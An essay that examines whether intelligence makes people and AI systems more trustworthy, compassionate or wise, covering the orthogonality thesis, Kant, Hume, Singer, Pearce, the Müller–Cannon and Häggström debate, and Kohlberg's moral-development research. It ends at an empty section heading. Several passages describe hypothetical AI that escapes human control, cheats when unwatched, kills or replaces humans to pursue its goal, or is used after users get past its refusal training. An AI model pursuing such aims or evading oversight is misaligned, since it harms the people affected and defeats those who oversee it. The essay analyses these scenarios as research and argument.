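# Does intelligence bring trustworthiness, compassion and spiritual insight, in people and in AI?

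## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether intelligent people are also better people, and the question now extends to AI. Large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from enormous amounts of human writing) have quickly become more capable, and some of their makers expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. There is no agreement on how such a system would treat people. One hopeful answer is that intelligent people tend to be more trustworthy, compassionate and deeply insightful than others, so a very intelligent AI should be too.

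### Who makes the claim

Thompson (2025) argues at length in *Solace* that brighter minds tend toward compassion. Alan Thompson is an AI adviser who used to consult for the families of child prodigies and chaired a committee for gifted families at Mensa, the high-IQ society. He cites a century of research on gifted children and says that language models now follow the same pattern, so people who fear superintelligence should take comfort. He discusses one apparent counterexample, the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, whose IQ he gives as 167, and attributes his crimes to childhood trauma. That may be right, but it would mean that something other than intelligence determined how Kaczynski behaved.

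In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, makes a more careful claim. He grants that a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intellect from decent aims to that extent. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with widening empathy and with the abolition of slavery.

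Other forms of the argument circulate online. Some people use game theory to argue that a clever enough AI will cooperate, because it will work out that treating others as you would like them to treat you is a stable strategy for agents who keep dealing with each other. They often add that humans, elephants and dolphins are both clever and empathic. Others argue that thinking well includes telling better from worse, so a mind that can see why a proof is elegant will also see why wrecking a living planet is ugly, and couldn't keep a destructive goal without contradicting itself. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which collects reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes the unqualified assertion that a massive superintelligence "will naturally be compassionate".

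The belief extends beyond enthusiasts. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies (with plans fixed in advance) with 3,895 participants. In one study, people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, which went from very unintelligent to superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough. The instructions defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, so nothing in the story implied kindness. Participants still rated the upgraded agent as more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The increase was nearly twice as large for OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations, the usual unit of spread) as for Tom (0.56). When Myers and Everett asked another group directly what such an upgrade would change, people expected more trustworthiness and, oddly, more danger. The studies suggest that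 many people infer moral qualities from intelligence without prompting, but they can't show whether the inference is correct.

### What the words mean

The claim is hard to test while "smart" and "good" stay this loose.

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as finding the next shape in a series. Intelligence, or general mental ability, is what those scores have in common, and IQ tests estimate it. The nearest counterpart in AI is capability, meaning how well a system performs across many tasks. Philosophers who write about AI often use a simpler definition. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes the common view that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals, whatever those goals are.

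Trustworthiness means being honest and keeping commitments even when a person could gain by doing otherwise and nobody would notice. By this deliberately strict definition, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because the customer is counting it hasn't shown trustworthiness. People can also be trusted without being trustworthy, as successful fraudsters are.

Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it, while cognitive empathy is knowing what another feels, with or without caring. A fraudster who sells worthless bonds to widowers may understand their loneliness better than their own children do, so he has intelligence and cognitive empathy but no compassion. Compassion can also occur without much cognitive empathy, as when a husband badly wants to cheer up his wife but can't work out why she is upset. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay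 on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats compassion as having an emotional component. If it does, compassion is hard to establish in a machine, since researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI feels anything. They can, however, measure compassionate language and helpful conduct.

A person can also have either compassion or trustworthiness without the other. A debt collector may be honest about every penny but quite cold, and a warm friend may reveal a secret out of pity for the person it concerns.

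Wisdom is good judgement about how to live and about hard human problems. Researchers measure it by asking people to describe themselves or by having judges rate their answers to dilemmas, and both methods are less reliable than an IQ test. An aunt who lends her savings to a gambling nephew for the third time is compassionate but has poor judgement. A woman who left school at twelve and would do badly on an IQ test may still be the person her village consults about its quarrels.

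Spiritual insight is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means the understanding of self and reality that contemplative and religious traditions say changes how a person lives. A discussion published by Georgetown University's Berkley Center considers whether AI could attain prajñā, the Buddhist term for insight into ultimate reality, and distinguishes this from imitating human thinking. Peters (2022), a Christian theologian, asks in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* whether the highest good is intelligence or love, and argues that even technologically advanced intelligence would remain morally ambiguous. So some people who take spiritual insight seriously wouldn't expect it to increase with test scores. By the definition used here, a professor who explains Buddhist philosophy flawlessly for decades may still lack spiritual insight if it never changes how he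 lives, while a monk transformed by his practice could have it despite being bad at arithmetic.

### Four different claims

"Intelligence brings goodness" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would sink each of them.

The claim may be true by definition. Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) comes close to making it so. On its account, a mind with "full-spectrum" intelligence grasps what experiences, including pain, are like from the inside, whereas a machine that only manipulates symbols can't know or care what it is doing, however powerful it becomes. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) also ties intelligence to benevolence, with care as the driver of intelligence. An experiment can't refute a definition, but it can show that the definition doesn't fit the machines people are building. If a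 system designs drugs and wins lawsuits while being indifferent to suffering, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't help the people it affects. Defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve arbitrary goals, on the other hand, excludes goodness from the start. The online argument about elegance does include a factual claim, that a talent for spotting quality in one field must spread to all the others. A system that is superb at mathematics but obtuse about cruelty would be evidence against it.

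The claim may instead be that intelligence causes goodness. In that case, making an agent more intelligent while changing nothing else should improve its conduct, and the claim fails if careful comparisons of this kind find no improvement. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) distinguish three ways this could work. Intelligence could lead an agent to behave well as a means to its own ends, to develop lasting benevolent dispositions, or to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each of these either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI that nobody deliberately designed to be benevolent.

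The game-theory argument depends on good conduct benefiting the agent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The golden rule can be part of one when players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. But constant mutual betrayal can also be an equilibrium of the same repeated game, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee the cooperative one. An agent that is too powerful to punish, or that can cheat unseen, also loses its incentive to behave well just when trustworthiness would begin to matter. Aaronson's argument about education avoids this problem because he thinks learning changes an agent's goals. That argument would be hard to defend if educated people turned out to have no better aims than others of the same wealth and upbringing.

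A weaker claim is that more intelligent people tend to be better people. Researchers measure this kind of link with the correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1. They convert each person's two scores into distances from the average, in standard deviations, multiply the two numbers together and take the mean of those products. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation. As an illustration, suppose that intelligence and compassion correlated at 0.2 and that both followed the usual bell curve. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then on average be 0.4 standard deviations above average in compassion, ahead of about 66% of people. If two strangers were picked at random, the more intelligent one would be the more compassionate about 56 times in 100, so the link would be real but a poor reason to trust a particular person.

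A correlation near zero or below in large representative samples would refute this claim, ideally using measures of conduct, since people can flatter themselves on a questionnaire. Even a real correlation may come from a common cause, something that raises both measures without either affecting the other. For example, a calm, well-off home might help a child do better on tests and also make it easier for the child to be kind. That cause would not apply to a machine, which has no childhood. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, accepts that at least some people grow kinder as they learn, but argues that this is a contingent fact about humans. Machines can also have common causes. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to the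 safety training that companies deliberately add.

The remaining possibility is copying, in which a machine that learns from people picks up their decency along with their skills. Assessing this requires a rough idea of how language models learn. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The penalty is -log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty across a large part of everything humans have published. This makes the model better at continuing both a letter of condolence and a con man's pitch.

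Post-training comes next. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want, then use reinforcement learning. People or other models grade the model's answers, and the procedure makes highly graded ones more likely. Together the two stages produce the persona, the character that the model presents to users. Thompson mentions that Anthropic trained its model Claude on a written "constitution" that drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that ethical reasoning emerges in these models "naturally, without explicit programming".

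If a model becomes good by copying human writing, its intelligence helps it absorb the goodness but isn't the source of it. The claim would fail if equally capable models, pretrained on much the same writing, behaved very differently, or if a little further training could remove the decency without reducing the skill. Myers and Everett say that capable models without safety training don't show the same moral alignment. If they are right, pretraining alone isn't enough, though human writing could still make good behaviour easier to train.

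Thompson moves between all of these claims. Thompson says that brighter minds "tend toward" compassion, which is a correlation, and then that moral reasoning seems to spring from intelligence itself, which is a cause. Thompson also attributes Claude's ethics partly to its training data, and ends by calling kindness the only intelligent response, which is close to a definition. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. In particular, even a strong correlation among children can't establish a causal link in machines.

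### Knowing, caring and acting

The word "good" covers three questions: whether an agent knows what is good, whether it cares, and whether it acts accordingly.

Myers and Everett's questionnaires separate knowing from caring. For what they call moral competence, they asked whether Tom or OmegaAI understands moral norms, can predict good and bad outcomes, and can explain why an action was wrong. For moral motivation, they asked about concern to avoid harm, a wish to help, and fairness. It's reasonable to expect intelligence to help with everything on the first list, and the bond salesman would rate highly on all of it. The distinction matters for Thompson's evidence because he relies on GPT-4's high score on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. That score is evidence of moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 cares about anyone, or how it would behave with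 something at stake.

Acting needs its own question because people who know what is right and care about it still fail to do it. Someone may think bullying is wrong, for example, yet keep quiet while a colleague is bullied. Psychologists call this difference between what people judge right and what they do the judgement-action gap. People can also act well without caring, like the shopkeeper whose customer counts the change, and the same may be true of AI. Myers and Everett argue that the usual training methods produce behaviour that complies with human preferences but may not produce an inner concern for human welfare. Nobody can observe that concern directly, so researchers have to infer it from whether good conduct continues when it no longer brings a benefit and when no one seems to be watching.

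The answers also depend on what "good" turns out to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI whose moral code is to maximise wellbeing for all life. It might decide that happy machines could replace humans because they would produce wellbeing more efficiently. Such a system would know what is good by its own code, care about it and act on it.

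## Philosophical arguments on whether better reasoning leads to better aims

Philosophers argued about whether reasoning improves people's aims long before computers existed. Socrates, Immanuel Kant, Peter Singer and David Pearce each describe how better thinking might produce better conduct. Numbering the steps of their arguments makes their assumptions easier to see.

### Four arguments for a link

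In Plato's dialogues, Socrates maintains that nobody does wrong knowingly. As a reason to expect good behaviour from intelligent agents, his view becomes:

1. Everyone wants what is good for them.
2. Doing wrong is bad for the person who does it.
3. So people who do wrong have mistaken something bad for something good.
4. Greater intelligence corrects such mistakes.
5. So more intelligent agents do less wrong.

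In the *Protagoras*, Socrates compares bad choices to errors of eyesight. Nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and someone who could measure them properly wouldn't be fooled. This explains well why people drink too much and regret it the next day. It's less convincing for embezzlement, since the thief may have measured everything correctly and expect to get away with it. Socrates then has to rely on the claim that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer even when nobody finds out, which he defends in the *Republic* by arguing that injustice disorders the soul. Perhaps it does in people, but that doesn't show that cheating would harm a machine that gains by it and has no peace of mind to lose.

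People also seem to do things they know are bad for them, like a doctor who smokes. Aristotle raised this objection against Socrates. A defender of Socrates can reply that the doctor doesn't *really* know that smoking is bad. But if real knowledge is by definition the kind people act on, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that someone has it.

Kant's argument, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), doesn't depend on wrongdoing being bad for anyone's soul:

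1. A rational agent acts on principles.
2. Reason endorses only principles that the agent could will everyone to follow.
3. "Make false promises when short of money" fails this test, because if everyone did it nobody would believe a promise.
4. So a fully rational agent makes no false promises.
5. Greater intelligence makes an agent more rational.

If this argument works, it leads to trustworthiness in the strict sense, since the reason against lying holds even when a lie would benefit the liar and go unnoticed. Critics mostly attack the second step. An egoist can accept the principle that everyone should look after themselves, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent has every reason to try to win and still feel no urge to help him. Kant answers that the egoist will sometimes need help, so he can't consistently will a world in which nobody gives any. This answer has some force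 for human beings, but much less for an agent powerful enough never to need help.

The step from intelligence to rationality is even shakier, and Kant offers little support for it. He opens the *Groundwork* by warning that intelligence and wit can do great harm when the will behind them is bad, and that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous. He also thought that ordinary people could recognise their duty without philosophy. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) attributes to Kant the view that higher rationality or intelligence brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it, but that view fits his idea of rationality better than it fits intelligence. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that any agreement among rational agents would cover only those with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be extremely good at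 getting results without having them.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gives a more historical argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares reasoning to an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go:

1. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else.
2. So they learn to give impartial reasons, which hold no matter who benefits.
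3. An impartial reason to protect members of my own group from suffering is also a reason to protect outsiders who suffer in the same way.
4. People who notice this widen their concern in order to be consistent.

This is a plausible description of how some people came to oppose slavery. But it assumes a need for other people's approval, which a solitary or very powerful agent might not have. People can also become consistent by no longer claiming to be impartial. A man can say frankly that he puts his own family first and expects his neighbours to do the same. Singer accepted something close to this in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he concluded that no argument gives everyone an overwhelming reason to act morally. So reasoning leads towards impartiality in people who already want to justify themselves to others. Since most people do, Singer may have found a real tendency in human societies,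 though not a rule for every possible mind.

Pearce, whose essay Qualia Computing published, relies on understanding instead of consistency:

1. Another creature's pain is a real feature of the world, so a mind that fails to grasp it is missing something.
2. Fully grasping a pain means feeling it as one's own.
3. Nobody wantonly inflicts a pain that they feel as their own.
4. So a superintelligence with complete understanding wouldn't wantonly hurt anyone.

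Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person. He admits that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He attributes this to a defect in their understanding that IQ tests don't detect, and he thinks ordinary people have a milder form of it.

Gordon Worley, commenting on the essay, objects that this assumes a superintelligence would understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself. Humans may work roughly like that, but there are other ways to understand someone. A doctor born unable to feel pain could still learn exactly which injuries hurt, how much and for how long. Similarly, a machine could use patterns in behaviour to predict everything a frightened person will say and do, without feeling fear itself. The reply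 on the site is that such a machine might still take over the world but would lack full understanding, so Pearce's conclusion wouldn't cover it.

Sharing another's pain may not lead to kindness. Someone who feels a stranger's distress can leave the room instead of helping, and a machine with control over its own workings might switch the feeling off. Pearce also suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might rebuild humans as blissful "smart angels" rather than keep them as they are. Many people would regard that as a threat.

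### Hume and Aristotle on the limits of reasoning

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denied that reason could set people's aims. On his account, we use reasoning to learn how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and what causes what. Neither kind of knowledge leads people to act unless they have a relevant desire. A man who learns that his kitchen is on fire runs because he doesn't want to burn. Hume concluded that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable.

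Hume accepted that reasoning can change what people want. A desire can rest on a false belief, and a woman who wants to give money to a charity will stop wanting to once she discovers that it's a fraud. Reasoning can also show people that their chosen means won't work. So intelligence can improve the conduct of anyone who already cares about others, and Hume thought that nearly everyone has some natural sympathy. If intelligent people turned out to be kinder on average, he could say that their sympathy was better informed. On this account, better information alone would not make an agent with no sympathy kinder.

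Some philosophers think reason can judge aims to a greater extent than Hume allowed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about what either will feel like. Most people would call this preference irrational, which suggests that at least some aims can be irrational. But the man might still be brilliant at engineering, or at planning his life around this preference.

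In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates cleverness, the ability to reach whatever target one has set, from practical wisdom. Cleverness is admirable when the target is good and mere villainy when it's bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires good character, because bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thought that character came largely from habit and upbringing. He also observed that young people can excel at mathematics but lack practical wisdom, which takes experience. On this view, good judgement requires intelligence, but more intelligence can't make up for a lack of character or experience.

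*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, between intelligence as pursuing a given goal efficiently and wisdom as involving the question of whether the goal is worth pursuing. The paper rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. Its argument relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, so it isn't independent support for that thesis.

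### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended this separation to all possible agents. He proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. He pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, set at right angles on a graph where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. One such agent is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

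The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Parfit's man could have all of these skills, so Bostrom can accept that the man is irrational and still count him as intelligent.

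Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Bostrom points out that even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs or desires.

People often read more into the thesis than Bostrom claims. He states in a footnote that it is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. He also thinks we can sometimes predict an AI's goals. If competent designers set out to give it a certain goal, it will probably have that goal, and a detailed copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the person copied. He says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips,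 than one with human-like values. This engineering claim, which he made a decade before ChatGPT, could be false even if the thesis is true.

*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from the modest claim to a much stronger one about what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism seems fair. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) more carefully takes the thesis to mean that building a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, including concern for human welfare. That is a good reason to check what a system will do, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

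### Why moral truth would not be enough

The thesis may seem to assume that morality is a matter of taste. Moral realists believe that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, one might expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths along with truths about physics, and to act on them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that for better reasoning to lead to better aims, three things must all be true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". To illustrate what happens without it, he imagines an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go and has worked out that killing everyone would help. The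 AI may correctly conclude that doing so would violate the Ten Commandments, and then answer, "Yes, but so what".

Intelligence is most likely to help a machine learn what people want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. This weakens the old worry that a machine would grant requests too literally, as in the story of King Midas, but a machine might still understand what people want and not care about it.

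Philosophers disagree about whether there could be an amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but feels no inclination to avoid it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Motivational internalists hold that moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, and many of them deny that amoralists exist. They say that when a supposed amoralist calls lying wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Externalists think it is possible to know that an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

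Whether the internalists are right matters less than one might expect for predicting what an AI will do. Even if they are right and an indifferent machine doesn't fully understand the word "wrong", Bostrom observes that it could lack whatever faculty such understanding requires and still plan superbly. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgement brings some motivation, so a thief who feels a pang of guilt and steals anyway is consistent with their view. Dung likewise thinks the argument from realism to a moral superintelligence misunderstands what internalism implies.

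Someone who finds each of the three conditions plausible could still doubt that all of them are true. If they were independent and each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). These numbers are only an illustration, and Häggström doesn't give any, but he is sceptical that all three conditions are true. He argues that uncertainty about this should lower our estimate of the risk from AI, but not to zero.

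A machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still be bad for humans. If morality required only maximising pleasure, the machine would have a reason to replace people with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. Häggström recalls that Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure, while humans and animals would keep the Milky Way.

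### Would an intelligent agent change its goals?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but only for instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to pursue a goal one already has. The usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous combines this thesis with the premise that such an AI would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think that an AI would need general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, to escape human control, and that the two premises are therefore both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

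Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess against a small child. The adult may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Their next example is a much-improved Go program that can reason about things outside the game, and works out that robbing a bank would help it bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could have that thought but never the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two thoughts looks arbitrary to them. They argue that because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, a mind that exceeds ours in every respect should be able to as well.

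Häggström agrees that it would be *able* to, but replies that reflection needs a standard for comparing goals, and an agent that cares only about paperclips will compare them by the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce the most. If "better" means "leads to more paperclips" to this agent, then concluding that protecting ecosystems was better would be an error, which a superintelligence should be good at avoiding.

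A paperclip maximiser might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines an even stronger AI that offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser calculates that accepting would result in more paperclips, so it agrees. Bostrom describes a gentler case. An agent may miss good deals because nobody believes it will keep its word, so it could have reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Intelligence can lead to trustworthiness in this way, but only when others can inspect the agent's goals and the agent needs their cooperation. A superintelligence might be very hard to inspect.

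Häggström's reply is persuasive for an agent with a single fixed goal, though he concedes that it is slightly circular to assume such agents are possible, since that is part of what is in dispute. People have more than one goal. A father who works too much can criticise his ambition because he loves his children, and an AI with several competing aims might do something similar. But another man may reflect just as carefully and give up his friends for his career. Müller and Cannon give good grounds for expecting intelligent agents to reconsider their goals, but not for expecting the new goals to be kinder. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since they think instrumentally intelligent systems could do very serious damage.

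The truth may lie between the two positions. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals and asking where the path ends, so that the agent's goals stop changing. Nearly any goal can be an endpoint if orthogonality is right, whereas if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, every path leads to the same one. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, each attracting the agents that start near it. The goals that developers first gave an AI would then matter a great deal, even if it later revised them.

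### Are language models an exception?

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, denies that orthogonality applies to the AI systems people now use. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that no real intelligence can separate its knowledge from its values, because it needs values to decide what deserves attention.

Heylighen begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without checking everything. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could score them all against a goal. Living things avoid such a search because evolution has given them many rough guides to what matters, such as pain and taste. In his view, language models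 avoid it because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and absorb human values in the process. He says there is zero probability that such a model would propose using human flesh if asked to maximise paperclip production.

Heylighen is right that an intelligent system needs some sense of relevance, but that sense need not be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game, because they estimate how strong a position is, and those estimates involve no ethics. Heylighen could answer that chess is a very narrow domain. But even a machine planning a factory, which has to take into account that termites threaten wooden beams and that local residents may object, can do so without caring what happens to the residents.

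Heylighen's own discussion of misuse also undermines the idea that ability and decency always go together. He accepts that users may ask a model for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note, that developers must train it to refuse, and that people can sometimes get around this training. When they do, the model uses its skills for a bad goal, which is the combination that orthogonality allows. He also holds that language models have only "acquired preferences" and no feelings. If so, they might reliably give kind answers but wouldn't have compassion.

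Heylighen's argument still has some value, because it is mostly about one family of machines that companies have built, while Bostrom's thesis covers every possible agent. A paperclip maximiser could be possible and still be an unlikely product of training on human writing. How reliable that training is remains a factual question, and Heylighen's paper contains no experiments of its own.

### From possibility to frequency

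Philosophical argument can settle whether intelligence and good aims *must* go together. If intelligence means skill at achieving goals, it seems they need not. To connect that skill to good conduct, Socrates, Kant, Singer and Pearce each need something else, such as a soul that wrongdoing would harm or a wish to justify oneself to others, and a very intelligent agent could lack it.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists several brilliant people who did evil things, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's lethal experiments on prisoners. These cases are enough to refute the claim that intelligence always makes people good, but not the claim that it usually does, or that it makes them somewhat more likely to be good.

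Dung reports Aaronson's contrary observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is the right kind of evidence for a tendency, but it needs a comparison with less brilliant people in similar circumstances, and many leading scientists had personal reasons to oppose a regime that persecuted them or their colleagues. For AI, how often intelligence comes with good aims depends on which of the many possible agents developers build, and the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser is very little evidence about that.

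## How moral judgement and care develop in people

Children's reasoning improves greatly as they grow up, so if better reasoning leads to better aims, their aims should improve too. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how children come to tell right from wrong, and most later researchers either build on their work or dispute it.

### Piaget and Kohlberg

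In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget described telling children pairs of stories and asking which child was naughtier. In one pair, a boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups when he opens a door, and another boy breaks one cup while climbing up to take some jam. Younger children often picked the first boy because he did more damage, while older children tended to pick the second because of what he was trying to do. Piaget also watched children play marbles, and concluded that they start out treating rules as fixed orders and later see them as agreements that players can change. He thought they learned this mainly by playing and quarrelling with each other. As Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019) explain in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*, Piaget believed that thought lags behind action, so children cooperate long before they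 understand what they are doing.

Kohlberg put more weight on reasoning. From the 1950s he interviewed people about moral dilemmas. In the best known, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying, and a druggist has discovered a drug that could save her. The ingredients cost $200 and the druggist charges $2,000. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have stolen it, but scored only people's reasons, not their yes or no answers. He sorted the reasons into six stages.

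| Level | Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | It avoids punishment |
| Preconventional | 2 | It gets people what they want, including by fair exchange |
| Conventional | 3 | It is what a good husband, daughter or friend would do |
| Conventional | 4 | It upholds the law and the social order |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects rights and agreements that a society could justify to its members |
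| Postconventional | 6 | It follows universal principles of justice |

A person reasoning at stage 2 might say that Heinz should steal the drug because living without his wife would make him more miserable than a year in prison. Someone at stage 4 might say he shouldn't, because the law would soon break down if desperate people robbed shops. Someone at stage 5 might defend the theft because any fair agreement about property would make an exception when a life depends on it. Each stage allows either verdict. At stage 2, for example, someone who thought prison would be worse for Heinz than losing his wife would tell him not to steal the drug.

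Kohlberg claimed that everyone goes through the stages in this order, though at different speeds, and that most people never get past stage 4.

Kohlberg thought that people needed better reasoning to progress through the stages, but that reasoning alone wasn't enough. Even stage 2 requires a child to keep two people's wants in mind, since a fair exchange has to suit both. Stage 5 requires someone to imagine laws that don't exist and compare them with the ones that do. This depends on what Piaget called formal operations, the ability to reason about hypothetical cases, which begins to appear at around age twelve. People need this ability to reach stage 5, but many who have it don't get there. In a 1975 article, Kohlberg estimated that over half of older adolescents and adults were capable of formal reasoning, and that only about a tenth of those applied principled reasoning (stages 5 and 6)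 to moral questions. He thought people also needed practice in seeing disputes from other people's positions.

### What the Defining Issues Test measures

Interviews are slow to score, and people can't always explain how they reached a judgement. In the 1970s James Rest, of the University of Minnesota, devised a multiple-choice alternative called the Defining Issues Test (DIT). It presents six dilemmas, each followed by twelve considerations that might bear on the decision. People rate the importance of each consideration and then rank the top four. In the traditional scoring, these four receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the person's score is the percentage of points across all six dilemmas that go to postconventional considerations.

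Scores rise steeply with education. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports that education accounts for 30–50% of the differences in scores, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.71. Across a dozen studies with 755 college students, scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first year and the last. Scores also correlate at above 0.6 with how well people understand moral arguments. These are large effects, but the people reporting them developed the test.

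Researchers disagree about whether the DIT measures anything beyond intelligence. Rest and colleagues say that its scores predict other outcomes even after allowing for verbal ability and general intelligence. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. They scored higher than both average pupils their age and college freshmen four or five years older. But their advantage appeared to come from their verbal ability, and Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the test measures anything distinct from it. If it doesn't, the link between intelligence and DIT scores is partly a link between one verbal test and another. Good readers may just be quicker to recognise which considerations sound most sophisticated.

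People taking the DIT can also choose considerations that don't reflect their own views. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked conservative students to answer as a radical would, and the students' scores went up. Emler and colleagues argued that the test mostly measures political outlook. Rest and colleagues reject this, though they report correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 between DIT scores and political attitudes.

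A bigger problem with using the DIT as evidence of goodness is that it wasn't designed to measure kindness. Rest and colleagues distinguish "macromorality", which concerns laws and institutions, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those around them, such as whether they are helpful or remember a friend's birthday. They say that Kohlberg's approach is most useful for macromorality. One of the considerations for the Heinz dilemma is whether a man who loved his wife that much would naturally steal. Ranking it highly lowers the score, because the scoring treats appeals to personal affection as an early form of reasoning. A devoted nurse who thinks mainly about the person in front of her could therefore score below a colleague who cares less about patients but has read some political philosophy.

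### From judgement to conduct

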